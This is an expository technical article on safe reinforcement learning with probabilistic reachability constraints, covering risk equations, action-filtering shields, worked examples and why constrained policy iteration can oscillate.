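# Safe reinforcement learning with probabilistic reachability constraints: how limits on the risk of each action work in planning

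## Markov decision processes and the probability of reaching an unsafe state

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent should collect as much reward as it can while keeping some measure of danger acceptable. One such measure is the probability that the agent ever enters an unsafe state, such as one where a robot hits a person or a tank overflows. A designer specifies which states are unsafe and sets a threshold, θ, for the largest acceptable probability. This limit is called a probabilistic reachability constraint.

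A simple way to apply the limit to one action at a time is to exclude, in every state, the actions that are too likely to lead to an unsafe state, and then take the most rewarding of those that remain. This is difficult because the risk of an action usually depends on what comes after it. A driver who turns onto an icy road is fairly safe if she then slows down and in serious danger if she speeds up, so a rule that restricts her later choices changes the risk of the turn.

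Instead of setting a threshold, a designer could attach a large negative reward to the unsafe states. Geibel and Wysotzki, in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2005), objected that the designer then has no idea how large the probability of failure will be. They added that in a chemical plant, where the reward is the yield, it seems wrong to measure an explosion that may kill people on the same scale. Their notion of risk also differs from that of many earlier studies, which measured the variance of the reward. In their experiments, a policy that ran into the unsafe states as fast as possible had no higher variance than one that reached the goal as fast as possible.

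### States, actions and rewards

A Markov decision process (MDP) models an agent whose actions can have random outcomes. It consists of states, a set of actions for each state, a reward for each step, and transition probabilities, where T(s' | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s' when the agent takes action a in state s. This probability depends only on s and a, not on how the agent reached s. An episode ends when the agent reaches a terminal state. Terminal states include unsafe states, the goal, and any other harmless ending.

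A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions. A memoryless policy depends only on the current state, while a history-dependent policy can also use earlier states and actions. Either kind can be deterministic or pick actions at random with set probabilities.

To compare policies, planners add up the rewards and usually discount them, so that a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times its face value, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The value V^π(s) is the expected discounted total from state s when the agent follows π. The action value Q^π(s,a) is the expected total when the agent takes a first and follows π from then on. For a deterministic policy, looking one step ahead ties the two together:

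Q^π(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s' | s, a) V^π(s')

V^π(s) = Q^π(s, π(s))

Here r(s,a) is the expected reward of the step, and the sum runs over all possible next states s'. These are the Bellman equations for π. They form a linear system with one unknown per state, which a computer can solve directly.

Policy iteration uses such solutions to find an optimal policy. It alternates between evaluation, which solves for V^π, and improvement, which switches each state to the action with the highest Q^π. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof that the switch never lowers the value of any state. Taking the new action once and then returning to the old policy is at least as good as following the old policy throughout. The same holds for following the new policy for two steps, for three, and so on, and in the limit for following it throughout. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic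 policies, and every round brings a strict improvement until none is possible, so the procedure stops at an optimal policy. The argument assumes that the agent has the same actions available in every round.

Value iteration starts from any guess for V and improves it without fully evaluating a policy at each step. Each sweep uses the current V to replace every V(s) with the largest value of r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s' | s, a) V(s') over the actions a. With γ below 1, each sweep shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size, so V converges to the optimal values from any starting guess.

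### State risk, action risk and minimal risk

Risk has the same structure as value. The state risk P^π(s) is the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state when the agent starts in s and follows π. The action risk P^π(s,a) is that probability when the agent takes a first and follows π afterwards. Unsafe states have risk 1 and all other terminal states have risk 0. Everywhere else,

P^π(s,a) = Σ T(s' | s, a) P^π(s')

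P^π(s) = P^π(s, π(s))

If the policy picks actions at random, P^π(s) is the average of the action risks, weighted by the policy's probabilities. The superscript π denotes the continuation, which is the policy the agent is assumed to follow after the action being judged. The action risk depends on this continuation as well as on the state and the action.

One continuation has a special place. The minimal risk P_min is the risk when the agent behaves as safely as the environment permits:

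P_min(s,a) = Σ T(s' | s, a) P_min(s')

P_min(s) = the smallest P_min(s,a) over the actions a in s

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) base their analysis of action filters in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* on P_min, the minimum probability of reaching an unsafe state. They note that there is always a policy that attains this minimum in every state at once. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* that a memoryless deterministic policy is enough. P_min depends only on the environment, so it does not change when the agent's policy changes.

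Some work counts only failures that come soon enough. The horizon-bounded risk P^π(s; n) is the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps. Its recursion counts down:

P^π(s,a; n) = Σ T(s' | s, a) P^π(s'; n−1)

At n = 0 the risk is 1 in unsafe states and 0 in all others. At n = 1 no further steps follow the action, so the risk depends on that action alone. A longer horizon can only add failures, so the bounded risk never falls as n grows, and it approaches the unbounded risk in the limit. Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2023) state both facts in *Uniformly constrained reinforcement learning*. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a bounded constraint. The agent must keep the probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps of the start below a given bound, without knowing the transition probabilities in advance.

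### Why risk carries no discount

Geibel and Wysotzki write risk as an expected sum of costs. The agent incurs a cost of 1 if it enters an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. Entering an unsafe state ends the episode, so the total cost is either 0 or 1, and its expected value is the probability of entering an unsafe state. This works only if the discount factor is 1. With a smaller factor γ, a failure at step t adds γ^t to the sum, and Geibel and Wysotzki observe that the expected sum then never exceeds the true risk. The shortfall is largest for failures far in the future.

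*Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) shows that a discounted safety value is the probability of staying safe in an episode that stops at random, with probability 1 − γ after each step. With γ = 0.95, such an episode lasts 20 steps on average. The discounted value is the right measure for a machine whose running time is random in this way. For any other machine, a policy's discounted risk can be below θ even though the policy breaks the limit. Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki had already insisted, in *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), that an agent must not discount its probability of failure, even if it discounts its rewards.

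The discount factor γ < 1 makes errors shrink in value iteration. Without it, the risk equations can have many solutions. For example, suppose a state w has two actions. "Wait" leads back to w with certainty, and "cross" leads to an unsafe state with probability 0.4 and to the goal with probability 0.6. The equation for minimal risk in w is x = min(x, 0.4), which every number from 0 to 0.4 solves. The true minimal risk is 0, since an agent that waits forever never fails. Iteration stays at 0 if the initial guess is 0, but drops to 0.4 and stops there if the initial guess is 1.

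If every policy ends the episode with probability 1, no such loop exists and the solution is unique. If loops do exist, the correct risk is the least solution. Chatterjee and colleagues also describe how to make the solution for minimal risk unique. They find the states from which the agent can avoid the unsafe states with certainty, set the risk of those states to 0, and solve for the rest. The same method works for a fixed policy if the risk is set to 0 in the states from which that policy cannot reach an unsafe state.

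Iterating the minimal-risk equations from 0 approaches their least solution from below, so a planner that stops early underestimates the risk. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, reject plain value iteration because their safety guarantee needs an upper bound. An upper bound is easy to verify. If applying the right-hand side of the equations to a list of candidate risks raises none of them, every candidate is at least as large as the true minimal risk. In state w, the candidate 0.4 passes this check, so it is an upper bound, although a loose one. Removing the loops first gives tighter bounds, and *On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators* (2025) describes how to do this. For minimal risk, the reduction merges every set of states in which the agent can stay forever into a single safe ending. Iteration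 then converges to the same answer from any starting guess.

### A two-state example

Lee and colleagues devised a very small MDP that makes it easy to see how the risk of an action depends on what happens afterwards. It has two ordinary states, s1 and s2, an unsafe terminal state X and a goal G. Each step gives a reward of −1, and the discount factor is 0.95. The agent starts in s1, with X on its left and s2 on its right, and chooses to move left (L) or right (R). It moves in the chosen direction with probability p = 0.7 and in the opposite direction otherwise. In s2 the agent has no choice of action. It returns to s1 with probability 0.7 and reaches G with probability 0.3.

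Since only s1 offers a choice, there are just two memoryless deterministic policies, "always L" and "always R". Both end the episode with probability 1. A return to s1 takes two moves and has probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 under always L and 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 under always R, so the chance of going round ten times is below one in a thousand in either case. The risk equations therefore have a single solution. Under always L they are

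P(s1) = 0.7 + 0.3 P(s2)

P(s2) = 0.7 P(s1)

Substitution gives P(s1) = 0.7 / 0.79 = 0.886 and P(s2) = 0.620. Under always R, the first equation becomes P(s1) = 0.3 + 0.7 P(s2) and the second is unchanged, which gives P(s1) = 0.3 / 0.51 = 0.588 and P(s2) = 0.412.

The two remaining action risks mix one action with the other continuation. If the agent takes R once and then always L, its risk is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.620 = 0.734. If it takes L once and then always R, the risk is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.412 = 0.824. Solving the Bellman equations for the rewards in the same way completes the picture:

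| First action in s1 | Continuation | Action risk | Expected discounted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | always L | 0.886 | −1.585 |
| R | always L | 0.734 | −2.366 |
| L | always R | 0.824 | −1.851 |
| R | always R | 0.588 | −2.985 |

Action L thus has a risk of 0.824 if the agent always takes R afterwards and 0.886 under the other continuation. For R, the corresponding risks are 0.588 and 0.734. Always taking R is the safest policy, so 0.824 and 0.588 are the minimal risks of the two actions. With a threshold of 0.85, L is allowed under one continuation but not the other, which is enough to make policy iteration switch back and forth forever. Ranking the actions would not cause this problem, because L is riskier than R under both continuations. The problem arises because the threshold is fixed while the risk of L changes with the continuation.

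The riskier policy also has the higher value: V(s1) is −1.585 under always L and −2.985 under always R. Each step gives a reward of −1, and the episode ends when the agent reaches X. Always L ends the episode on the first move with probability 0.7 and lasts 1.65 moves on average, while always R lasts 3.33. Because X and G both have value 0, failing quickly is as good for the agent as succeeding quickly. Policy iteration without a limit on risk therefore settles on always L. Starting from always R, it computes a higher action value for L (−1.851 against −2.985), switches to L, and does not switch back after the next evaluation.

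A penalty for entering X would change the agent's preference abruptly. By the equations above, always L is the better policy for penalties below about 4.3, and always R is better above that. A designer who tries penalties of 1, 2 and 4 gets a risk of 0.886 each time, while a penalty of 5 lowers it to 0.588. This is a small example of the objection that Geibel and Wysotzki raised.

The risk of reaching an unsafe state within one move is 0.7 for always L and 0.3 for always R. It rises to 0.847 and 0.447 within three moves, and to 0.884 and 0.554 within seven. By then always L has nearly reached its final risk of 0.886, while always R is still 0.034 below its final risk. A short horizon therefore understates the risk more for the policy whose episodes last longer. Discounting the risk at 0.95 has a comparable effect and would lower the figure for always L from 0.886 to about 0.82.

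Other policies fall between these two by using randomness and memory. Suppose the limit on risk from the start is 0.75. Always L exceeds this limit, while always R stays well below it. An agent that chooses between them at random once, at the start, with probability 0.54 for always L, has a risk of just under 0.75 and an expected reward of about −2.23, compared with −2.985 for always R. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues allow history-dependent policies because there may be no optimal memoryless policy when reward is discounted and risk is not. Lee and colleagues allow only deterministic policies, which they consider easier to explain, and so give up the extra reward.

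The amount of reward given up for safety depends on the environment. In the two-state example, the safer policy nearly doubles the cost. Geibel and Wysotzki tested a grid of 36 cells, 11 of them unsafe, in which a move went in an unintended direction with probability 0.21. The policy with the highest reward had an average value of 0.46 and left two ordinary cells with a risk above the threshold of 0.13. The policy with the lowest risk kept every ordinary cell below the threshold and still had an average value of 0.442.

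### Where the threshold applies

A designer can put the threshold θ on the start state, on every state, or on every action. A threshold on the start state s0 limits the chance of failure over the whole episode, P^π(s0) ≤ θ. Heck and colleagues and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues both use this constraint. A threshold on every state requires P^π(s) ≤ θ in any state the agent may reach. *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications* (Zhou, Booher and colleagues, 2024) similarly imposes its constraints on all reachable states. A threshold on every action removes from each state s the actions whose risk P(s,a) exceeds θ under a chosen continuation, and the agent picks the most rewarding of the remaining actions.

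## Rules for deciding which actions are allowed

A rule that allows or blocks single actions compares the risk of each action with a limit. To compute that risk, it has to assume a continuation. The main rules differ in the limit, the continuation, or both:

| Rule | Action a passes in state s if | Continuation | States where no action passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero tolerance | P_min(s,a) = 0 | safest possible | those with P_min(s) > 0 |
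| Minimal-risk threshold | P_min(s,a) ≤ θ | safest possible | those with P_min(s) > θ |
| Current-policy threshold | P^π(s,a) ≤ θ | current policy π | vary with π |
| Relative rule (0 ≤ δ ≤ 1) | δ · P_min(s,a) ≤ P_min(s) | safest possible | none |
| Horizon-bounded threshold | P_min(s,a; n) ≤ θ | safest possible for n − 1 further steps | those with P_min(s; n) > θ |

In state s1 of the two-state example, the minimal risk is 0.824 for L and 0.588 for R, and the rules allow different actions. Zero tolerance blocks both. A minimal-risk threshold of 0.85 allows both, 0.75 allows only R, and 0.5 allows neither. The relative rule allows L for every δ up to 0.714.

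If no action passes, the designer has to decide what the agent does instead. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) note in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a shield, a filter that blocks or replaces actions that are too risky, formally does not exist in this case. In practice, they advise lowering the safety requirement if possible. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, recommends taking the safest action. The agent then always has an action to take, but where P_min(s) is above θ, even the safest action breaks the limit.

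### Zero tolerance and why it is exact

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, applied the zero-tolerance rule to reinforcement learning. Their method builds a shield before learning starts, using a description of unsafe behaviour and a coarse model of the environment that lists the possible outcomes of each action but not their probabilities. It treats the environment as an opponent that can pick any of these outcomes. The winning region, W, is the set of states from which the agent can stay safe whatever the opponent picks. If the model lists exactly the outcomes that have positive probability, W consists of the states with P_min(s) = 0.

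Könighofer and colleagues describe how to find W by working backwards from the unsafe states. The procedure marks these states as dangerous, then adds any state in which every action might lead to a dangerous state, and repeats this step until there are no more to add. The remaining states form W. In their example, a drone flies between buildings and the wind can push it off course. A cell is dangerous if both flying north and flying east might end in a building, however rarely the wind blows hard enough to cause a crash.

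Such a shield accounts for what could happen after an action, as in the water tank example of Alshiekh and colleagues. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres, so from 94 litres the tank could reach its capacity before the agent is allowed to close the valve again.

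Under zero tolerance, an action is allowed if all its possible next states lie in W. This test covers only one step, but it guarantees that an agent starting in W has an allowed action at every step of the episode and never fails. An allowed action always exists because every state s in W has P_min(s) = 0, so some action there has a minimal risk of 0. This risk is an average of the minimal risks of the possible next states, and since none of those can be negative, they must all be 0, which means that all the possible next states lie in W. The agent never fails because each allowed action keeps it in W, which contains no unsafe state. The guarantee holds however the agent chooses among the allowed actions, even if it chooses randomly or its choices change during learning.

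The rule also doesn't block any safe policy. Suppose a policy has some chance of taking a blocked action. That action has a possible outcome s' outside W, and from there the agent fails with probability at least P_min(s') > 0, whatever it does next. The policy's total risk is therefore positive, so it is not safe under zero tolerance. The policies that use only allowed actions are therefore exactly the policies with a risk of 0.

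Cano Córdoba proves that, among all filters that guarantee safety by giving the agent a list of allowed actions, only this one interferes with every agent as little as possible. He also shows that the result depends on the kind of requirement. Suppose the agent must take action a at least once, at a time of its own choosing. Any filter that enforces this must at some point allow only a, which interferes with an agent that would have taken a one step later, so no filter is the least intrusive for all agents.

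When the model is coarse, the rule is exact only relative to that model. For each blocked action, Alshiekh and colleagues construct an MDP that fits the model and everything the agent has seen so far, and in which the action creates a positive risk of failure whatever the agent does next. The action may still be harmless in the real environment, and the safety guarantee fails if the environment can do something that the model leaves out.

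A shield can either give the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses, or check the chosen action and replace it if it is unsafe. A shield that replaces actions has to stay in place after training, because the learned policy may still propose unsafe actions. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent rank several actions, and the shield picks the highest-ranked safe one. In one of their grid worlds, only an agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for rejected ones found the best path.

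They also tested shields on a simulated car, the water tank and the Atari game Seaquest. Each shield for the grid worlds, the car and the tank took about two seconds or less to build. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one still crashed at the end of training. In Seaquest the shield prevented all violations without changing the agent's score. The shielded agents did at least as well as the unshielded ones in all of these tests, and in most they learned faster.

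### Fixed thresholds

Zero tolerance is of little use where every action carries some risk. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a drone that cannot rule out a collision with other aircraft if they behave very irregularly. A minimal-risk threshold replaces the 0 in the test with a small θ and leaves the rest of the rule unchanged, so the set of allowed actions still depends only on the environment. As Alshiekh and colleagues point out, an agent behind a fixed filter faces an ordinary MDP, so learning algorithms that converge in MDPs also converge here.

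A current-policy threshold uses the agent's current policy π as the continuation. If π takes only actions that pass, its risk is at most θ in every state, because P^π(s) = P^π(s, π(s)). The test is therefore accurate as long as the agent keeps following π. But a learning agent uses the test to find better actions, and once it switches to one, the continuation is no longer π. In the two-state example with θ = 0.85, L passes when the policy is always R but fails once the agent switches to always L, which can make policy iteration oscillate.

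This rule can also leave a state with no allowed actions even though a safe policy exists. With θ = 0.7 and a policy that always chooses L, the risks in s1 are 0.886 for L and 0.734 for R, so the rule allows neither, although always choosing R has a risk of only 0.588. An agent that stops in such a state never finds the safe policy. In *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) handle this with an algorithm that maximises reward in states where the current policy is safe and minimises a measure of risk everywhere else.

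Yang and colleagues study deterministic environments with zero tolerance, where the exact measure of risk does not matter. Two of their measures are a discounted count of violations and γ^N, where N is the number of steps until the first violation. Both are 0 in exactly the states from which the policy never violates the constraint, so discounting causes no error when the threshold is 0, although it can make a policy that breaches a positive threshold appear to meet it.

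### The relative rule

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) compare each action with the safest one in the same state. Their δ-shield allows action a in state s if δ · P_min(s,a) ≤ P_min(s), where P_min(s,a) is the minimal risk of the action and P_min(s) is that of the safest action. For positive δ, an action's minimal risk may therefore be at most 1/δ times that of the safest action. Setting δ = 1 allows only the safest actions, δ = 0.5 allows up to twice the minimum risk, and δ = 0 allows every action.

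The safest action in each state is always allowed, so the agent always has an action to take. For the same reason, blocking the other actions leaves all minimal risks unchanged. A computer can therefore work out the allowed actions for each state separately, and a designer can change δ while the agent is running without any new computation. When the agent stops making progress, Jansen and colleagues lower δ a little to allow more actions, then restore it once progress resumes.

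Because the limit is relative, it is strictest in the safest states. If P_min(s) = 0, the rule blocks every action with a positive minimal risk, even a risk of one in a million. This happened in all the test environments of Heck and colleagues, where the agent could avoid failure entirely. If P_min(s) = 0.4 and δ = 0.5, the rule permits a risk of 0.8. A variant that allows a fixed amount of risk above P_min(s) still permits some risk when P_min(s) = 0, but Heck and colleagues found that it often exceeded the limit on total risk.

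Cano Córdoba's relative rule compares probabilities of staying safe instead of probabilities of failure. An action passes if 1 − P_min(s,a) is at least λ times 1 − P_min(s), where λ lies between 0 and 1. In a state with a minimal risk of 0.1, this rule with λ = 0.5 allows risks up to 0.55, while the δ-shield with δ = 0.5 allows risks up to 0.2. In a state with a minimal risk of 0, the relative rule with λ = 0.9 still allows risks up to 0.1, whereas the δ-shield allows none.

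Cano Córdoba also compares his relative rule with a fixed threshold. Suppose the safest action in a state avoids failure with probability 0.75. A fixed threshold of 0.6 blocks every action with a lower probability of avoiding failure, while the relative rule with λ = 0.6 allows actions with a probability as low as 0.45 (0.6 × 0.75). The fixed threshold is stricter in critical states, but sometimes no action meets it.

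### Looking a fixed number of steps ahead

Each of these rules has a version that counts only failures within a finite horizon. Designers often need this version, Könighofer and colleagues explain, because in a system that runs indefinitely, a failure with a tiny probability at every moment eventually happens with probability 1. If the agent cannot prevent such failures, every action has a minimal risk of 1. A fixed threshold below 1 then blocks every action, and the relative rule blocks none. Könighofer and colleagues suggest setting the horizon to the mission time, the expected battery life or the time that a safety procedure takes. Jansen and colleagues add that their model of the environment is approximate and its errors accumulate over longer horizons.

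A short horizon can make an action look safer than it is. In the two-state example with θ = 0.75, action L is allowed for n = 1, where its risk is 0.7, but not for n = 3, where its minimal risk is 0.763. With a short horizon, even zero tolerance is not exact and can allow actions after which failure is unavoidable. Suppose a car drives towards a cliff, needs 12 steps to stop and checks only 10 steps ahead. When the cliff is 11 steps away, the car can no longer stop in time, but every action is allowed because no failure lies within the horizon. A horizon as long as the number of states is always enough to make zero tolerance exact, because the backward search for dangerous states adds at least one state per round until it stops.

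Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues used bounded look-ahead to shield agents that play Atari games. Their method needs only an emulator of the game, which it uses to explore possible futures up to a limited depth. They wrote 42 safety properties for 31 games and found that the best available agents violated most of them. The shield improved the agents' overall safety.

### How allowed risks add up

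Under both the minimal-risk threshold and the relative rule, an action's risk is calculated on the assumption that the agent will behave as safely as possible afterwards. Neither rule enforces this. The test at the next step doesn't count the risk already taken, so the agent can take another. This weakness doesn't depend on the horizon.

Suppose the agent makes ten choices in a row. Each time it can take a careful action, which has no risk, or a risky one, which leads to an unsafe state with probability 0.1. After any choice the agent could be careful for the rest of the episode, so the minimal risk of the risky action is 0.1 every time, and a threshold of θ = 0.1 allows it all ten times. An agent that always takes the risky action reaches an unsafe state with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or about 0.65. With n choices of this kind and a threshold of θ, the total risk can reach 1 − (1 − θ)^n, which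 approaches 1 as n grows.

The proof for zero tolerance does not carry over to this case. It relies on the fact that if the next states' minimal risks average 0, each of them must be 0, but if they average 0.1, individual values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. In this example, the risky action leads either to an unsafe state, whose risk is 1, or to the next choice, where the minimal risk is 0 again. An agent that survives therefore has the whole allowance of 0.1 again.

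Heck and colleagues show the same effect in a three-state chain where some risk is unavoidable. The agent passes through s0, s1 and s2 in turn. In s0 and s1 it can move on safely or take an action that fails with probability 0.1. In s2 it has no choice and fails with probability 0.1. The minimal risk is 0.1 in all three states, and the risky action has a minimal risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 in both s0 and s1. A threshold of 0.2 allows this action, and so does the relative rule with δ = 0.5. An agent that takes it in both states fails with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, which exceeds the threshold and is 2.71 times the minimal risk.

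An agent that takes the risky action only once has a total risk of 0.19, which is within the limit of 0.2. Whether the action is acceptable in s1 therefore depends on what the agent did in s0, which a rule based only on the current state cannot take into account. If such a rule allows the risky action in both states, the total risk can reach 0.271, and if it blocks the action in either state, it rules out a policy that stays within the limit.

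Könighofer and colleagues present this as a choice for the designer, using a chain of four steps in which the risky action again fails with probability 0.1. The total risk must not exceed 0.1, so the agent may take the risky action at most once. If the shield allows the action whenever careful behaviour afterwards would keep the risk within the limit, the agent can take it four times and fail with probability 0.344. The shield can instead allow it only if the agent has not taken it before, which requires a memory of earlier steps.

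If the agent can return to the same state, the total risk can approach 1 even in a very small MDP. Cano Córdoba gives an example with a single state where the agent can leave or stay. With illustrative numbers, leaving fails with probability 0.01 and otherwise ends the episode safely, while staying fails with probability 0.1 and otherwise returns the agent to the same state. Staying once and then leaving has a risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109, so staying is allowed under a minimal-risk threshold of 0.11 and under Cano Córdoba's relative rule with λ = 0.9. But an agent that stays with probability 0.99 at every visit fails with probability 0.91, and one that always stays is certain to fail.

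Lowering the threshold for each action only partly solves the problem. To keep the total risk over ten choices below 0.1, the threshold would have to be about 0.0105. In the ten-choice example, this blocks the risky action everywhere, even for an agent that would take it once and have a total risk of exactly 0.1. When the number of choices has no limit, as in the example with staying and leaving, no positive threshold on single actions can keep the total risk within its limit in every environment.

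Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices can lead to failure with high probability under their rule. They also describe a more cautious test, which calculates an action's risk as if the agent's later choices were the most dangerous ones instead of the safest. An action that passes this test with threshold θ has a risk of at most θ whatever the agent does later. They warn that the test may be too restrictive and leave the agent without any allowed action.

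The ten-choice example shows how easily this happens. With θ = 0.1, even the careful action fails the test at the first choice, because nine risky actions might follow it, with a total risk of 0.61. It fails at the next seven choices for the same reason, so actions pass only at the last two, even though an agent that is always careful has no risk.

### Experiments with PAC-MAN and a warehouse

Jansen and colleagues tested their δ-shield in 2020 on PAC-MAN, where the agent collects dots in a maze and must avoid ghosts. They learned how the ghosts move by observing them in small mazes, then used this to build a model without the dots, which do not affect safety. For a classic maze, the model had about 10^12 states, compared with 10^50 for the full game. They computed the shield with a ten-step horizon, which took almost six hours on a single processor core for the largest maze.

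The agent earned 10 points for each dot, lost 1 point per step, gained 500 for clearing the maze and lost 500 when a ghost caught it. The figures below cover 300 training games for each maze:

| Maze | Ghosts | Average score without shield | Average score with shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
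| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

The shield raised the score in every maze but improved safety much less in the larger ones. A game ends only when the agent clears the maze or a ghost catches it, so the 0% win rate in the largest maze means that practically every game there still ended in capture. The score still rose there because the agent collected more dots before being caught. According to Jansen and colleagues, a horizon of ten steps is too short to keep three or four ghosts from encircling the agent.

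The way they combined the risks from the ghosts may have contributed. To save time, they computed the minimal risk for each ghost separately and merged the results as if the captures were independent. But the safest way to escape one ghost can lead straight to another. In a corridor with a ghost at each end, the agent could escape either ghost alone but not both, so the merged risk is too low.

In the second experiment, the agent controlled a forklift that collected packages in a warehouse while other forklifts moved around it. The shield covered only the crossings nearest the exit, where traffic was heaviest. Without a shield, the agent succeeded in 16% of its runs and scored −186 on average. With two shielded crossings, it succeeded in 31% and scored −28, and with eight, it succeeded in 71% and scored 420. Shielding more than eight crossings had little further effect.

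## Why policy iteration with restricted actions can oscillate

A minimal-risk threshold understates the risk of an action if the agent later takes more risks. A planner can try to avoid this by assuming that the agent follows its current policy after the action. However, policy iteration may never converge when this current-policy threshold is added to it.

### The naive scheme

Each round starts from a deterministic policy π and has three steps:

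1. Evaluate π, which gives Q^π(s,a) and P^π(s,a) for every action in every state.
2. In each state s, keep the set A^π(s) of actions with P^π(s,a) ≤ θ.
3. Build a new policy π'. In each state it takes the action in A^π(s) with the highest Q^π(s,a). If A^π(s) is empty, it takes the action with the lowest P^π(s,a).

Lee and colleagues write each round as an operator T_θ that turns the current policy π into π' = T_θ(π), the starting policy for the next round. Unlike in ordinary policy iteration, the best action must come from A^π(s), a set that changes with π.

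The algorithm can settle only at a fixed point, which is a policy with T_θ(π) = π. *Uniformly constrained reinforcement learning* proves that at a fixed point, a state's risk is at most θ exactly when some action in that state passes the test. If P^π(s) ≤ θ, the policy's own action passes, because its risk is P^π(s). Conversely, if any action passes, the operator picks one that passes, and at a fixed point this action is π(s), so P^π(s) ≤ θ. The algorithm never settles on a policy in problems that have no fixed point, and some problems have none.

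### The two-state example, round by round

The two-state example is one of these problems when θ = 0.85. In s1 the agent chooses between L, towards the unsafe state X, and R, towards s2, from which it often returns to s1. Starting from always R, the scheme proceeds as follows:

| Round | Policy evaluated | Risk of L | Risk of R | Actions that pass | Next policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | always R | 0.824 | 0.588 | L and R | always L |
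| 2 | always L | 0.886 | 0.734 | R | always R |
| 3 | always R | 0.824 | 0.588 | L and R | always L |
| 4 | always L | 0.886 | 0.734 | R | always R |

L has the higher action value under both policies, so the agent chooses it whenever its risk is within the limit. Choosing L raises its risk above the limit, so the agent returns to R, which brings L's risk back within the limit. Each of the two policies leads to the other, so a different starting point doesn't help. The result depends on when the planner stops. After an odd number of rounds, its policy is to always take L, which has a risk of 0.886 and exceeds the limit, but the last risk it computed for L is 0.824, which is within the limit.

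The scheme oscillates when L passes under always R but fails under always L, which happens when 0.824 ≤ θ < 0.886. If θ is below this interval, L fails under both policies and the scheme settles on always R. If θ is above it, L passes under both and the scheme settles on always L.

The interval depends on p, the probability that the agent moves in the direction it chose. For p between 0.5 and 1, Lee and colleagues give the risk of L as 2p/(1 + p) under always R and p/(1 − p + p²) under always L. Subtracting the two gives the width of the interval:

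p(2p − 1)(1 − p) / (1 + p³)

The width is 0 at p = 0.5, where L and R have the same effect, and at p = 1, where L leads straight to X and the agent never returns to choose again. It peaks at about 0.066 when p is near 0.75. The problem occurs only in a narrow range of thresholds in this MDP, so a designer who tries a few values could easily miss it.

### The false premise

The scheme approves a new policy that takes action a at every visit to state s, but it uses the risk of taking a once and then following the old policy π. That risk can change when the policy changes.

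In the example, L leads to X immediately with probability 0.7 and brings the agent back to s1 with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If the agent takes R from then on, its risk on returning is 0.588, so its total risk is 0.7 + 0.21 × 0.588 = 0.824. If it keeps taking L, its risk on returning is 0.886, so its total risk is 0.7 + 0.21 × 0.886 = 0.886. Taking L on just the first two visits gives a risk of 0.873, which is above the limit.

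The figure of 0.824 is therefore correct for an agent that takes L on its first visit to s1 and R on every later visit. This agent stays within the limit and has an expected reward of −1.851, compared with −2.985 for always taking R. But it has to remember whether it has been in s1 before, and the scheme considers only memoryless policies.

Ordinary policy iteration also evaluates each action as if the agent took it once and then followed the current policy. This is harmless there because the agent switches only to actions that are at least as good as its current one. The corresponding condition for risk is P^π(s,a) ≤ P^π(s). *Uniformly constrained reinforcement learning* proves that, in MDPs whose episodes end with probability 1, a new policy that meets this condition in every state is at least as safe as the old one everywhere. The threshold test instead allows any action with a risk up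 to θ, even one that raises the current risk. Switching from R to L raises the risk from 0.588 to 0.824 if the agent takes L once, and further if it takes L again.

### Loops, and fixed points that exceed the limit

Policy iteration with restricted actions can oscillate only if the agent can return to a state it has left. Without such loops, the risks and values of the actions in a state depend only on choices in later states. If the planner breaks ties the same way each time, the last choices settle in the first round, the choices just before them settle in the second, and so on back to the start.

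The three-state chain of Heck and colleagues, where the agent can take a risky action in s0 and again in s1, illustrates this. Suppose that θ = 0.2, the risky action earns more reward, and the agent starts with a careful policy. The risky action has a risk of 0.19 in both states, which is below θ, so the new policy takes it twice and has a total risk of 0.271. In the next round, the action is still allowed in s1, but its risk in s0 is now 0.271, which exceeds θ. The scheme settles on a policy that is careful in s0 and risky in s1, with a total risk of 0.19.

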